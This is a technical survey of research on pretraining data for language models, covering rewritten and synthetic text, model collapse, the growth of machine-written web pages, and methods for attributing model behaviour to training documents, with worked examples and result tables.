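A learner with unlimited capacity and compute would gain nothing from rewritten text if the rewriting model added no outside knowledge, because the learner could work out everything in it from the original. In practice, rewriting models do add outside knowledge. They can pass on facts from their own training text, and they can correct a page's mistakes or introduce new ones. Much of the measured gain could therefore be distillation from a model trained on far more data, which would not help a developer whose best models have already trained on all the available text.

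### What rephrasing gains

Ardalani and colleagues found in their peer-reviewed study that mixtures of natural and rewritten text beat either kind alone, and that the best mixture changes with scale. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, examined such mixtures more closely. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds natural text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on natural text. But the natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl, so a developer who already filters well should expect a smaller gain.

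The best evidence that rewriting helps with scarce text comes from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the Stanford group behind the ensembles. The group used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to rewrite 164,000 web documents up to 32 times each, then trained 300-million-parameter models on mixtures of the rewrites and the originals. They measured loss on natural web text, so the improvement couldn't come merely from rewrites that resembled a benchmark. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41 nats, the same improvement as from 1.48 times as much real text, but the gains had nearly stopped by 32 rewrites per document.

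Joining all the versions of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the multiple to 1.64. Another method, which splits the original page into sections and inserts generated explanations of how each leads to the next, reached 1.80. The gains also combined with those from ensembles. The Llama model had learned from trillions of tokens, so the student had indirect access to far more than its own 200 million. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains all of the gains, partly because more capable students gained more, but they didn't train a rewriting model on the same small corpus.

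How much rewritten text helps depends heavily on the instruction given to the model that rewrites it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores over 12 benchmarks. Each training mixture in the table is half rewritten text and half FineWeb pages rated highly for educational value.

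| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highly rated FineWeb pages alone | 11.82 |
| DCLM alone | 13.77 |
| Mixture with Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.14 |
| Mixture with question–answer pairs | 14.58 |
| Mixture with tables | 14.83 |
| Mixture with worked maths problems | 15.31 |

Rewriting in the style of Wikipedia improved on the source pages but was worse than using DCLM. The more structured formats did better than DCLM. The best version in FinePhrase, the dataset that Niklaus and colleagues later released, scored 17.18. Some of this gain may come from practice with the format of the tests. In one comparison, tables raised the score on SQuAD, a question-and-answer reading test, by 18.7 points, while scores on two tests of everyday reasoning fell. An 18.7-point gain on one test raises the average by about 1.6 points.

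Rewriting can also recover pages that a filter would discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of the highly rated pages with rewritten versions of poorly rated ones, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. *RePro* (2025), which trains a rewriting model to stay faithful to its source, kept 77 percent of its gains when it rewrote only pages outside the high-quality set. These results are encouraging for developers short of text, because filters reject far more pages than they accept.

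The rewriting model can be small, since models with more than a billion parameters produced no better training text in most tests by Niklaus and colleagues. Variety in the output mattered more than following the instructions exactly. A Qwen model included a complete problem and solution in every output they checked, compared with 68 percent for the SmolLM2 model, yet SmolLM2's text was better for training. In a larger sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 of Qwen's began with the same word.

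DatologyAI, which sells data curation, makes stronger claims in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It writes that its method sets a new standard for the trade-off between accuracy and training cost, and that it helped build the 7-trillion-token dataset for Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B model. Niklaus and colleagues tested two of its rewriting strategies. Neither continuing a page in the same style (13.73) nor summarising it (13.01) beat plain DCLM. They didn't test DatologyAI's full pipeline, which combines several strategies with other forms of curation.

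Developers use generated text on a large scale. Niklaus and colleagues cite four reports, one from 2026, on recent models that trained on hundreds of billions of generated tokens, and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset includes text made by rephrasing two trillion tokens. It is hard to say how typical this is of the largest models released in 2026, because their developers often don't disclose the total number of training tokens. Even a total wouldn't show how much of the text a model wrote or how many real pages that text was based on.

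### What happens when models train on their own output

The main objection to generated text is model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained each generation of a small language model entirely on text from the generation before. Rare events disappeared from the output, and it became less varied.

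*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over the generations. A finite sample leaves out some rare content, a network can't represent the true distribution exactly, and training doesn't find the best network. The first alone can cause permanent losses. If a fact appears once on average in the text that a model generates for its successor, the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 1/e, or about 37 percent, in which case the successor can't learn it from that text.

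Total collapse would take much longer. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) considers a model that only counts how often each possible outcome occurs in D samples and generates new samples in those proportions. The expected number of rounds until only one outcome is left is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, that is far more rounds than anyone will run. But many rare facts could vanish in the first round.

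### Replacing real data or adding to it

Shumailov's experiment replaced the old data in every round. On the real web, generated pages mostly join the human ones, and developers can keep their old crawls. The simplest case that shows the difference is estimating an average from n real observations with variance σ². The estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. If each round draws n new observations around the latest estimate and discards the old ones, every round adds the same amount of error, and after t rounds the error variance is

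tσ²/n

If each round keeps all the earlier data, the new batch is a smaller and smaller part of the total and can move the estimate less and less. The error variance is then

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.64σ²/n. After ten rounds, the error variance is 10 times that of the real data alone if the old data are discarded, but only 1.55 times if they are kept. It stays bounded even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a more general version of this problem, in which the learner must also estimate the variance. In experiments as well as theory, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs when generated data accumulate alongside real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain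 mathematical conditions.

Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word for error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Ten batches of real observations would reduce the error variance to 0.1σ²/n. The accumulated data give 1.55σ²/n, which is collapse by the second definition but not the first. Keeping the real data stops the error from growing without limit, but the generated observations add no new information, and the ten accumulated batches are only as informative as about two thirds of the single real batch they started from.

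### Can a small share of generated text do harm?

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theorem from *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), according to which a share of generated data as small as 0.1 percent can keep a model from improving as its dataset grows.

An average again shows how this can happen, though it is far simpler than the theorem. Suppose that a share p of D observations comes from a model whose output is always too high by b. The mean squared error of the average is about

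σ²/D + p²b²

More data reduce the first term but not the second, so consistent errors raise what scaling laws call the irreducible loss. If b equals σ and p is 0.1 percent, the second term is only a millionth of σ² and exceeds the first after about a million observations, so progress stops at a very low error. If p is 24 percent, the second term is 0.058σ² and exceeds the first after only 17 observations. A theorem that improvement must end is therefore not very worrying without an estimate of how far the generated data are from the truth.

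Experiments with one or a few rounds of training on generated text have mostly found no collapse when the share of generated text is moderate. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rephrased text, but mixtures with wholly generated textbooks showed patterns that the theory predicts. Training on a mixture with two thirds textbooks gave worse results than training on unfiltered web text, while a mixture with one third gave better results once training passed about 20 billion tokens. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models kept their performance over one to three rounds with 10 to 20 percent generated data.

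A model's own output can even be useful. Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on real text mixed with text from another model of the same size. Its loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for a model trained on the real text alone. One explanation is that the new model combines what the old one learned with what it learns from the real text, much like an ensemble of two models. None of these experiments ran for enough rounds to rule out a slow loss of rare content.

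### Machine-written pages in the crawl

Developers can choose how much text to generate, but they have less control over how much generated text is already in a crawl. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

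This figure is a share of pages, not tokens, and it includes human writing that someone polished with a chatbot. It also depends on detectors that make mistakes. One detector caught only 15 percent of generated text in languages other than English, so Visokay and colleagues used it only for English. They estimated the rate of false alarms from pages crawled before 2022, when there was hardly any generated text, and used it to correct the later figures. They assume that human writing hasn't changed since then in ways that confuse the detectors more than their model allows.

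The machine-written share may be growing more slowly among new pages than across the whole web. Visokay and colleagues cite the marketing company Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Both results can be true, because adding new pages with a high but steady machine-written share still raises the share across the whole web.

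### Why ordinary filters miss it

Generated text is grammatical, contains plenty of stop words and is rarely broken code, so it passes the usual filtering rules even when it is wrong. Quality classifiers may also score it higher than other text, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the pages' scores. If thousands of sites use the same few models, the same false answer can appear on all of them, and a model is more likely to learn consistent errors than scattered ones.

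Missing rare content is even harder to detect. A page about a region's history can be accurate and well written but leave out an obscure event that a local author would have included. A filter that judges pages one at a time can't detect what is missing from the whole corpus, and the average loss hardly changes when something rare disappears. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse describe how it develops but don't offer a way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is affected.

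Developers can avoid most generated text by using crawls from before 2022, but those crawls contain nothing about later events. For newer text, they could favour well-connected websites. In August 2026, generated text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites and on 11.6 percent of pages from the most connected ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. But the most connected sites held only 2.7 percent of the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted.

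## What can a model's training data tell us about its behaviour?

A training corpus affects a model's loss, and also which facts the model gives, which phrases it repeats and which mistakes it makes. Researchers therefore try to explain a model's behaviour from its training data, as part of data-centric evaluation. Without any retraining, they can count how the corpus continues a given phrase, search it for passages that match an output, or estimate how much each document contributed to an answer. All three methods require access to the corpus, which few developers of leading models release. The methods explain frequent, formulaic text well but are much less reliable for other model behaviour.

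### Comparing predictions with counts

The simplest explanation of a prediction is that the model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus. A model with unlimited capacity that fully minimised its training loss would give each next token the probability

count(context followed by the token) / count(context)

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested how closely models match these frequencies. He used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile. He measured the mismatch by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

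Most contexts of 20 tokens or more occur only once, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of contexts that occur once. Izzo instead drew about 84,000 contexts of 1 to 64 tokens, spread as evenly as possible over different lengths and over counts from one to more than a million. The distance was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match, for 20 percent of them. Agreement generally improved with model size and with further training. The 12-billion-parameter model broke this trend, but only on single-token contexts, and the two largest models had started training with wrongly specified initial weights.

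Many of the close matches behind the 20 percent figure were templates and code, so the figure doesn't mean that counts explain a fifth of what a model writes. One match was the line break and "A:" that introduce an answer on a question-and-answer page, which occur together millions of times in the corpus. In the best-matching tenth of the sample, the typical context occurred about 22,000 times and almost always had the same continuation.

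### Noise in the counts

The typical context in the worst-matching tenth occurred only twice in the corpus. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the count gives the one token that followed it a probability of 100 percent. The 12-billion-parameter model's prediction was about as uncertain as a choice among 470 equally likely tokens. Izzo attributes most of the large mismatches to small counts like this one. In such cases, the model's prediction is probably closer to ordinary usage than the count is.

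A count of 25 is still small. If a continuation follows 5 of 25 occurrences, its observed share is 20 percent, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/25), or 8 percentage points. Its share in ordinary usage could plausibly be from about 4 to 36 percent, and reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 occurrences. The problem is worse when there are many possible continuations. If 50 are equally likely, 25 occurrences miss at least half of them, so even a perfect prediction would differ from the observed shares by a distance of 0.5 or more.

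This calculation assumes that the 25 occurrences are independent. If they came from five articles that each appeared on five websites, there would be only five independent observations, and the standard error would be 18 points. Garbled copies add an error that a larger count doesn't reduce. If a tenth of the copies break into stray code right after the phrase, a continuation with a true share of 20 percent will appear to have a share of 18 percent.

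Correcting phrase counts for duplicates and garbled copies doesn't always make them better at explaining a model's behaviour, because the model trained on those copies too. The raw count is the right one to use for a phrase that the model has memorised. For a rare phrase, the model has to generalise from similar ones, so the count is only a noisy estimate of what it could have learned.

Small samples don't explain every mismatch. One line of Java code that begins the declaration of a text field occurs 14,151 times, yet the distance was 0.79. If 310 equally common names followed it, which would give the same entropy, chance would account for a distance of only about 0.06. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the distance rose strongly with the entropy of the continuations (rank correlation 0.81 for the largest model). The mismatch was smaller for longer contexts.

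Izzo suspects that the transformer's design makes it hard to represent this kind of uncertainty from a short input. Another possible reason is that the model rarely had to predict from so little text. Pythia trains on windows of 2,048 tokens, so the Java line would have started a window only about seven times. Every other time the line appeared, the model could also use the code above it.

The output layer doesn't seem to be what keeps the trained models from matching the frequencies more closely. It can produce only a limited variety of predictions, because it computes each one from a vector of fixed length (2,560 numbers in the 2.8-billion-parameter model). But when Izzo fitted vectors of that length directly to the frequencies for his sample, he got a much closer match than any of the trained models. He fitted only 84,000 contexts, though, and such a close match might not be possible for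 the billions that a model is trained on.

### Word frequencies and benchmark scores

Counting can also help explain test scores. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared the words in a corpus with those in a benchmark using the unigram cross-entropy

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark and P(w) its share of the corpus. A lower value means that the corpus uses the benchmark's words more often. If a word makes up 1 percent of the benchmark, doubling its frequency in the corpus lowers the sum by 0.01 bits.

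They trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks they plot for this size, the cross-entropy ranked the three corpora in the same order as accuracy did. For example, FineWeb-Edu was best on science questions, while C4, despite its weaker reputation, was best on two tests of everyday situations. One reason is that these tests score a model by the probability it gives each possible answer, which depends partly on how common the words are.

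The comparison covers only three corpora, which also differ in genre and filtering. Kim and colleagues therefore varied the words within a single corpus. They ranked DCLM documents by how much each one lowered the cross-entropy with seven benchmarks, kept the top 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost linearly, by about 14 points per bit of reduction in cross-entropy. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Matching a benchmark's vocabulary may therefore raise a model's score on that benchmark without improving its general capability.

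Word frequencies also don't show whether a text makes sense or is true. Shuffling the words within every document in a corpus would leave the cross-entropy unchanged, as would swapping "Paris" and "Berlin" in equal numbers of sentences. The measure can help explain why one corpus suits a test better than another, but it can't identify what taught the model a particular answer.

### Searching the corpus for an output

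Search tools such as OLMoTrace (2025) find training passages that match part of a model's output word for word. Searching trillions of tokens requires a special index. Izzo counted his contexts with a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase therefore sit in one block, which a search can find by repeatedly halving the list. For 300 billion tokens, about 38 halvings are enough to find where the phrase's block begins.

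When a model's output matches text in its training corpus, the model could have copied it. A long, unusual match is good evidence of memorisation, but a short one could easily be a coincidence. Knowing how often human writing on the same subject matches the corpus would help, because common phrases and legal formulas will match no matter who wrote them.

Even an exact match between an output and a training passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the output. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which determines how the data shaped the model's behaviour. If a model gives the correct founding date of a town, a search may find the town's own website, but the model might have learned the date from fifty other pages and given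 the same answer without that one.

Finding no match proves little either, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase or a translation, or combined facts from several pages. A single misread character in a scanned book is enough to prevent an exact match. Matlin and colleagues also cite work in which the most influential examples for a fact often didn't state it. Some only made an answer more likely through general associations, such as which kinds of names go with which kinds of places. Search can therefore find possible sources, but estimating whether they influenced the answer requires another method.

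### The influence-function formula

Training data attribution aims to estimate what would have happened if an example had been missing or had counted for more. The classic method is the influence function, which Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, take from a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang:

influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

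Here z is a training example and z_test is the output to explain. The formula gives the change in the test loss per unit of extra weight on z, so a negative value means the example helps.

Training on z lowers the loss on z by moving the parameters opposite to the training gradient, ∇L(z). The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. A single example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but not where it curves steeply, because moving them there would sharply raise the loss on other examples. Multiplying the negative training gradient by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for this curvature and estimates how far the parameters would end up moving. The test gradient, ∇L(z_test), converts that movement into a change in the loss on the output.

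In the simplest case, a model's only parameter is the mean of 100 numbers. Suppose the mean is 10 and one of the numbers is 30. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for that number is 10 − 30, or −20. Removing the number takes away a hundredth of the total weight, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 0.2, to 9.8. The exact answer is 9.798. The formula is slightly off because it extrapolates along a straight line, and the errors can be much larger in a large network.

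### Why the formula needs approximations

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10^18 entries, too many to store or invert. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about 2 million. Researchers also add a constant, known as damping, to the curvature because H⁻¹ would otherwise be enormous in nearly flat directions.

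The training gradients are also a problem, because the method needs one for every example and each has as many entries as the model has parameters. The usual remedy is a random projection, which compresses each gradient into far fewer numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such a projection in *dattri-LLM* to run EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 graphics processors, and scored 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens each per second.

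At that rate, scoring all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline would take the four processors about 42 years, or 4,000 processors about two weeks. Storing the compressed gradients for later questions would take around 34 petabytes at two bytes per number. A large laboratory could do this for an important question, but probably not for every puzzling answer. In practice, researchers score a sample of the corpus or use a smaller model.

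### How accurate are the estimates?

The influence function also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the order of the examples made no difference. Neither is true of a language model that passes once through its corpus. Trajectory-based methods drop these assumptions and follow the effect of an example through the rest of the run. If the model trained on z at step s and training ended at step T, removing z from that step changes the test loss by roughly

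η_s ∇L(z_test)ᵀ (I − η_(T−1)H_(T−1)) … (I − η_(s+1)H_(s+1)) ∇L(z)

where η is the learning rate at each step, I is the identity matrix, and the test gradient is from the end of training. Each bracket estimates how one later step changes the effect of z. In a direction where ηH is 0.01, for example, every step removes 1 percent of the effect, so 37 percent is left after 100 steps.

Small errors build up in such a long product. If the true value of ηH were 0.010 and the estimate 0.011, the predicted effect would be 10 percent too small after 100 steps and 64 percent too small after 1,000.

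*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors by removing single examples from the step that used them and replaying the rest of the run. It distinguishes three sources of error: a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, the straight-line approximation, and small irreproducible differences in the computer's arithmetic. The largest mismatch with the training procedure was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects before and after Deng and colleagues corrected the formula for AdamW.

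| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 10^-3 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 10^-5 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10^-4 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10^-5 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10^-6 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 5 × 10^-7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

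The correction helped in every case, but the estimates were still poor at the higher learning rates for the digits and for Llama. Higher rates make each step larger, so the straight-line approximation is less accurate. On the digits, the estimates were nearly perfect for examples used in the last few steps and much worse for examples used early, when many steps remained.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to explain a pretrained model. In the text experiments, models that had already been pretrained were trained further at low learning rates. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.845 for GPT-2 with the AdamW formula, but that run had only 16 updates on 65,536 tokens, whereas Pythia's pretraining took 143,000 updates. No one has measured how accurate these formulas are over a full pretraining run of a large model, because checking them requires retraining the model.

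### Influence across a whole pretraining run

One way to study a full run is to ask a simpler question. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, asked how much each example moved a model towards the parameters it had at the end. If θ_t are the parameters before update t and θ* the final ones, the contribution of an update is

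‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_(t+1)‖²

which is positive when the update reduces the distance. They divided this among the examples in each update and applied it to 18 model configurations from Pythia and PolyPythia, a set of repeat runs with different random seeds.

Literature made a relatively larger contribution early in training, and science and computing did later. This pattern was broadly the same across model sizes and most seeds. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, updates from almost all examples pointed towards the final parameters in the first half of training, but near the end those from about 8 to 10 percent pointed away. Text that the largest Pythia model predicted poorly contributed most in the middle of training. Such text can include both difficult writing and garbled pages, so the result doesn't show which was useful.

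Nishida and colleagues had only 154 saved checkpoints per run, so they treated all the examples between two checkpoints as if the model had seen them at the first one. When they checked this shortcut on the 70-million-parameter model, its estimates correlated with the exact contributions at about 0.6 early in training, 0.8 in the middle and 0.95 late. The evidence for the shift from literature to science therefore depends partly on the less accurate early estimates. They also assumed plain gradient descent when calculating each example's contribution, although the models were trained with an Adam-type optimiser.

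A training example can move a model towards its final parameters without improving a particular answer. When Nishida and colleagues instead scored examples by how well their gradients matched those of test texts, the results depended on the subject of the tests, and the shift didn't consistently appear. Measuring movement towards the final parameters describes the course of training, but it can't show which documents led to a particular output.

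### Do different methods agree?

If the methods all measured the same influence, they should rank documents similarly. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for five tasks. For each model and task, they scored 1,000 documents using methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words.

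Methods that used different kinds of information agreed poorly. For example, rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity in meaning. Even among gradient-based methods, rankings from the influence function and from plain gradients had a negligible average correlation.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Within a family, this worked for more than 75 percent of pairs. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even if their full rankings differ. But the test fits a separate, possibly negative weight for each query, so two exactly opposite rankings would count as perfect agreement. Some of the high scores may therefore come from rankings that match for some queries and are reversed for others.

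Shared words were an especially weak guide for these fine-tuned models. Many of the instructions used the same templates, and word matching often retrieved documents for that reason. Gradients more often picked out examples that called for the same kind of response, such as refusing a request. This seems more relevant to what fine-tuning teaches, but the study measured only whether the methods agreed with each other, and they could all be wrong even when they agree.

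### Noise, method or training order?

In the experiments on handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.09 at the highest learning rate, even though the digits are clean, well-labelled images. Noise in the text can't explain that result, so even a perfectly clean corpus wouldn't make these formulas accurate over long runs. The correction for AdamW suggests that a better formula might be accurate.

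Training order and initial weights also limit what a corpus can explain about a model. Izzo compared models of the same design trained on the same corpus, but in a different order and from different initial weights. At 70 million parameters, two such models differed from each other more, on average, than either did from the corpus counts. At the two larger sizes he tested, they differed less from each other than from the counts. Nishida and colleagues found that changing the data order altered their results somewhat more than changing the initial weights did. So even an exact estimate of a document's influence applies only to one run. A claim about the corpus in general would need an average over several runs.

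Noise also causes a problem that neither a better formula nor repeated runs would fix. If four hundred sites carry the same news story, removing one copy changes almost nothing. Each copy therefore correctly gets a score near zero, even though the story as a whole may have had a large effect. Researchers could score the copies as a group, but they would first have to find them all, including the garbled ones. Adding up the separate scores isn't reliable, because the effect of removing a group can differ from the summed effects of removing each member alone.

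Garbled tokens can also receive high attribution scores only because the model can't predict them. Such a token produces a large loss and often a large gradient, which can dominate the score of an otherwise ordinary page. Nishida and colleagues note that earlier work found unusually large gradients for mislabelled examples. Attribution is therefore useful for finding some kinds of noise, but less reliable for explaining a model's answer.

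### Should attribution guide pretraining?

Despite these problems, Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should influence how developers choose pretraining data. They want researchers to find the property that made the highest-scoring documents useful, test it by changing the data, and turn it into a rule for choosing new text with little compute. They don't propose simply giving those documents more weight. A document that helped a model early on may be redundant once the model has learned from it, and a list of scores is of little use for a new corpus.

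In a 2025 study, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless pages. When they corrected for this and penalised only about 2 percent of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency. The method worked for models of up to 1 billion parameters.

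The result suggests that attribution can find something useful that whole-document filtering would miss. But Coalson and colleagues tested the larger models on the same text and reused the tokens chosen with the small model. As Matlin and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a new corpus, or whether a simple classifier for toxic tokens would do as well with less compute.

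The main objection to the proposal by Matlin and colleagues is that developers already have ways to choose training data. They can rank documents with a quality classifier or by how well a small model predicts them, and they can compare candidate corpora by training small models, as Magnusson and colleagues did. Such comparisons don't explain why one corpus is better, but they usually identify the better one. Matlin and colleagues also discuss the objections that the estimates are fragile and that a map from documents to abilities could help someone poison a corpus.

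In their study of attribution errors, Deng and colleagues chose examples during training by estimating their effect only a few steps ahead, where the formula is most accurate. In four tests on small image networks and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this worked as well as or better than scoring examples over a complete run and then retraining on the best. On the digits, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at the highest learning rate, and 25 at the lowest. Attribution may therefore be better for choosing the next batch of text than for explaining a finished model, although none of these tests involved pretraining a language model from scratch.

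Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say they would be proved wrong if rules derived from attribution beat classifiers and predictability scores on a new corpus. Both sides would have to use the same total compute, including the compute spent finding the rules.

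## How can a claimed link between data and behaviour be tested?

Word counts, search matches and attribution scores can suggest that some text in a corpus caused a behaviour. Researchers can test such a claim directly by changing the text, training again and checking whether the behaviour changes. Souly and colleagues did this by planting documents, and others remove or rewrite existing ones. Noise limits these experiments too, because searches for the relevant text miss some of it, and two training runs on identical data can produce different models.

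### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a model correctly names the capitals of countries that its corpus mentions often but not those of rarely mentioned ones. It may have learned each capital from sentences that state it. But a country with many such sentences also has more news reports, hotel listings and football results in the corpus, and the model could have learned the capital from those. Both explanations predict the same correlation. To separate them, an experimenter has to remove the sentences that state the capital, leave the other pages in place and retrain.

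Comparisons between whole corpora, such as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, have the same weakness, because the corpora differ in several ways at once.

### A recipe for changing the data

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a general procedure for testing such claims about pretraining. It requires the corpus in its original training order and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model family that provides both. The procedure has five steps:

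1. Choose questions that show the behaviour, such as facts that the model first got right at a particular checkpoint and still got right later.
2. Search the text used just before that checkpoint for documents relevant to those questions.
3. Replace or edit these documents and leave the rest in the same order.
4. Resume training from the previous checkpoint on the changed text.
5. Ask the questions again, and compare the answers with those of a model that resumed from the same checkpoint on the original text.

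A difference between the two models shows that the changed documents had an effect. It doesn't show that they were the only cause.

### What happened when facts were removed

The first experiments used simple facts that link two names, such as France and Paris. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that contained both names of a newly learned fact, 0.5 to 4.7 percent of all documents. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. When they instead replaced every document that contained either name, 17 to 44 percent of the total, the model no longer learned the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so general damage to the model can't explain the losses.

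Documents with both names therefore helped the model learn, but other text must have contributed too. The changes covered only 150 or 500 training steps, so the model had already seen pages about the same places. The harsher version removed nearly everything about those places, so its results don't show which other pages mattered.

Nadkarni and colleagues also made the opposite change, moving documents with both names to an earlier point in training, and the models learned more of the facts early, though not all of them. In a separate experiment on gender bias, they swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. This changed less than 1 percent of the tokens and reduced the models' tendency to answer more accurately when a pronoun fitted the stereotype.

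Exam questions are harder to trace because they often contain no pair of names to search for. Nadkarni and colleagues instead ranked documents by either shared words or similarity in meaning, then replaced the top 1,000 for each question. The table gives accuracy on questions the models had just learned, averaged over three runs. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25 to 28 percent.

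| Model and test | Questions | Original text | Word matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 160 | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 47 | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| 1B, SciQ | 424 | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| 7B, MMLU | 77 | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 50 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| 7B, SciQ | 353 | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

Every replacement lowered accuracy, and replacing word matches always lowered it more. But the models kept much of what they had learned, as they did with the simple facts.

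### How noise hides an effect

The results on the original text show how much two runs with the same setup can differ. The models had answered all these questions correctly the first time. The reruns started from the same checkpoint and used the same text in the same order, but they scored only 78 to 90 percent. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the difference to small irregularities that arise when many processors share the work.

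This is why the recipe compares the changed run with a rerun and not with the first model. For the 7-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA, replacing word matches would appear to lower the score by 35 points if the changed run were compared with the first model. The drop relative to the reruns is 13 points.

Variation between runs can hide small effects. Replacing meaning matches lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by 3.8 points, but the three runs on the changed text had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the drop could be chance. If single runs vary by 3 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Reducing that to half a point would take 72 runs of each kind, which is feasible for a short stretch of training but not for a full pretraining run.

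Searching for relevant documents adds a second kind of error. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge a sample of the documents their methods had found. Depending on the test and the method, only 10 to 61 percent contained enough information to answer the question. One of the researchers also judged a smaller sample and agreed only moderately with GPT-5.

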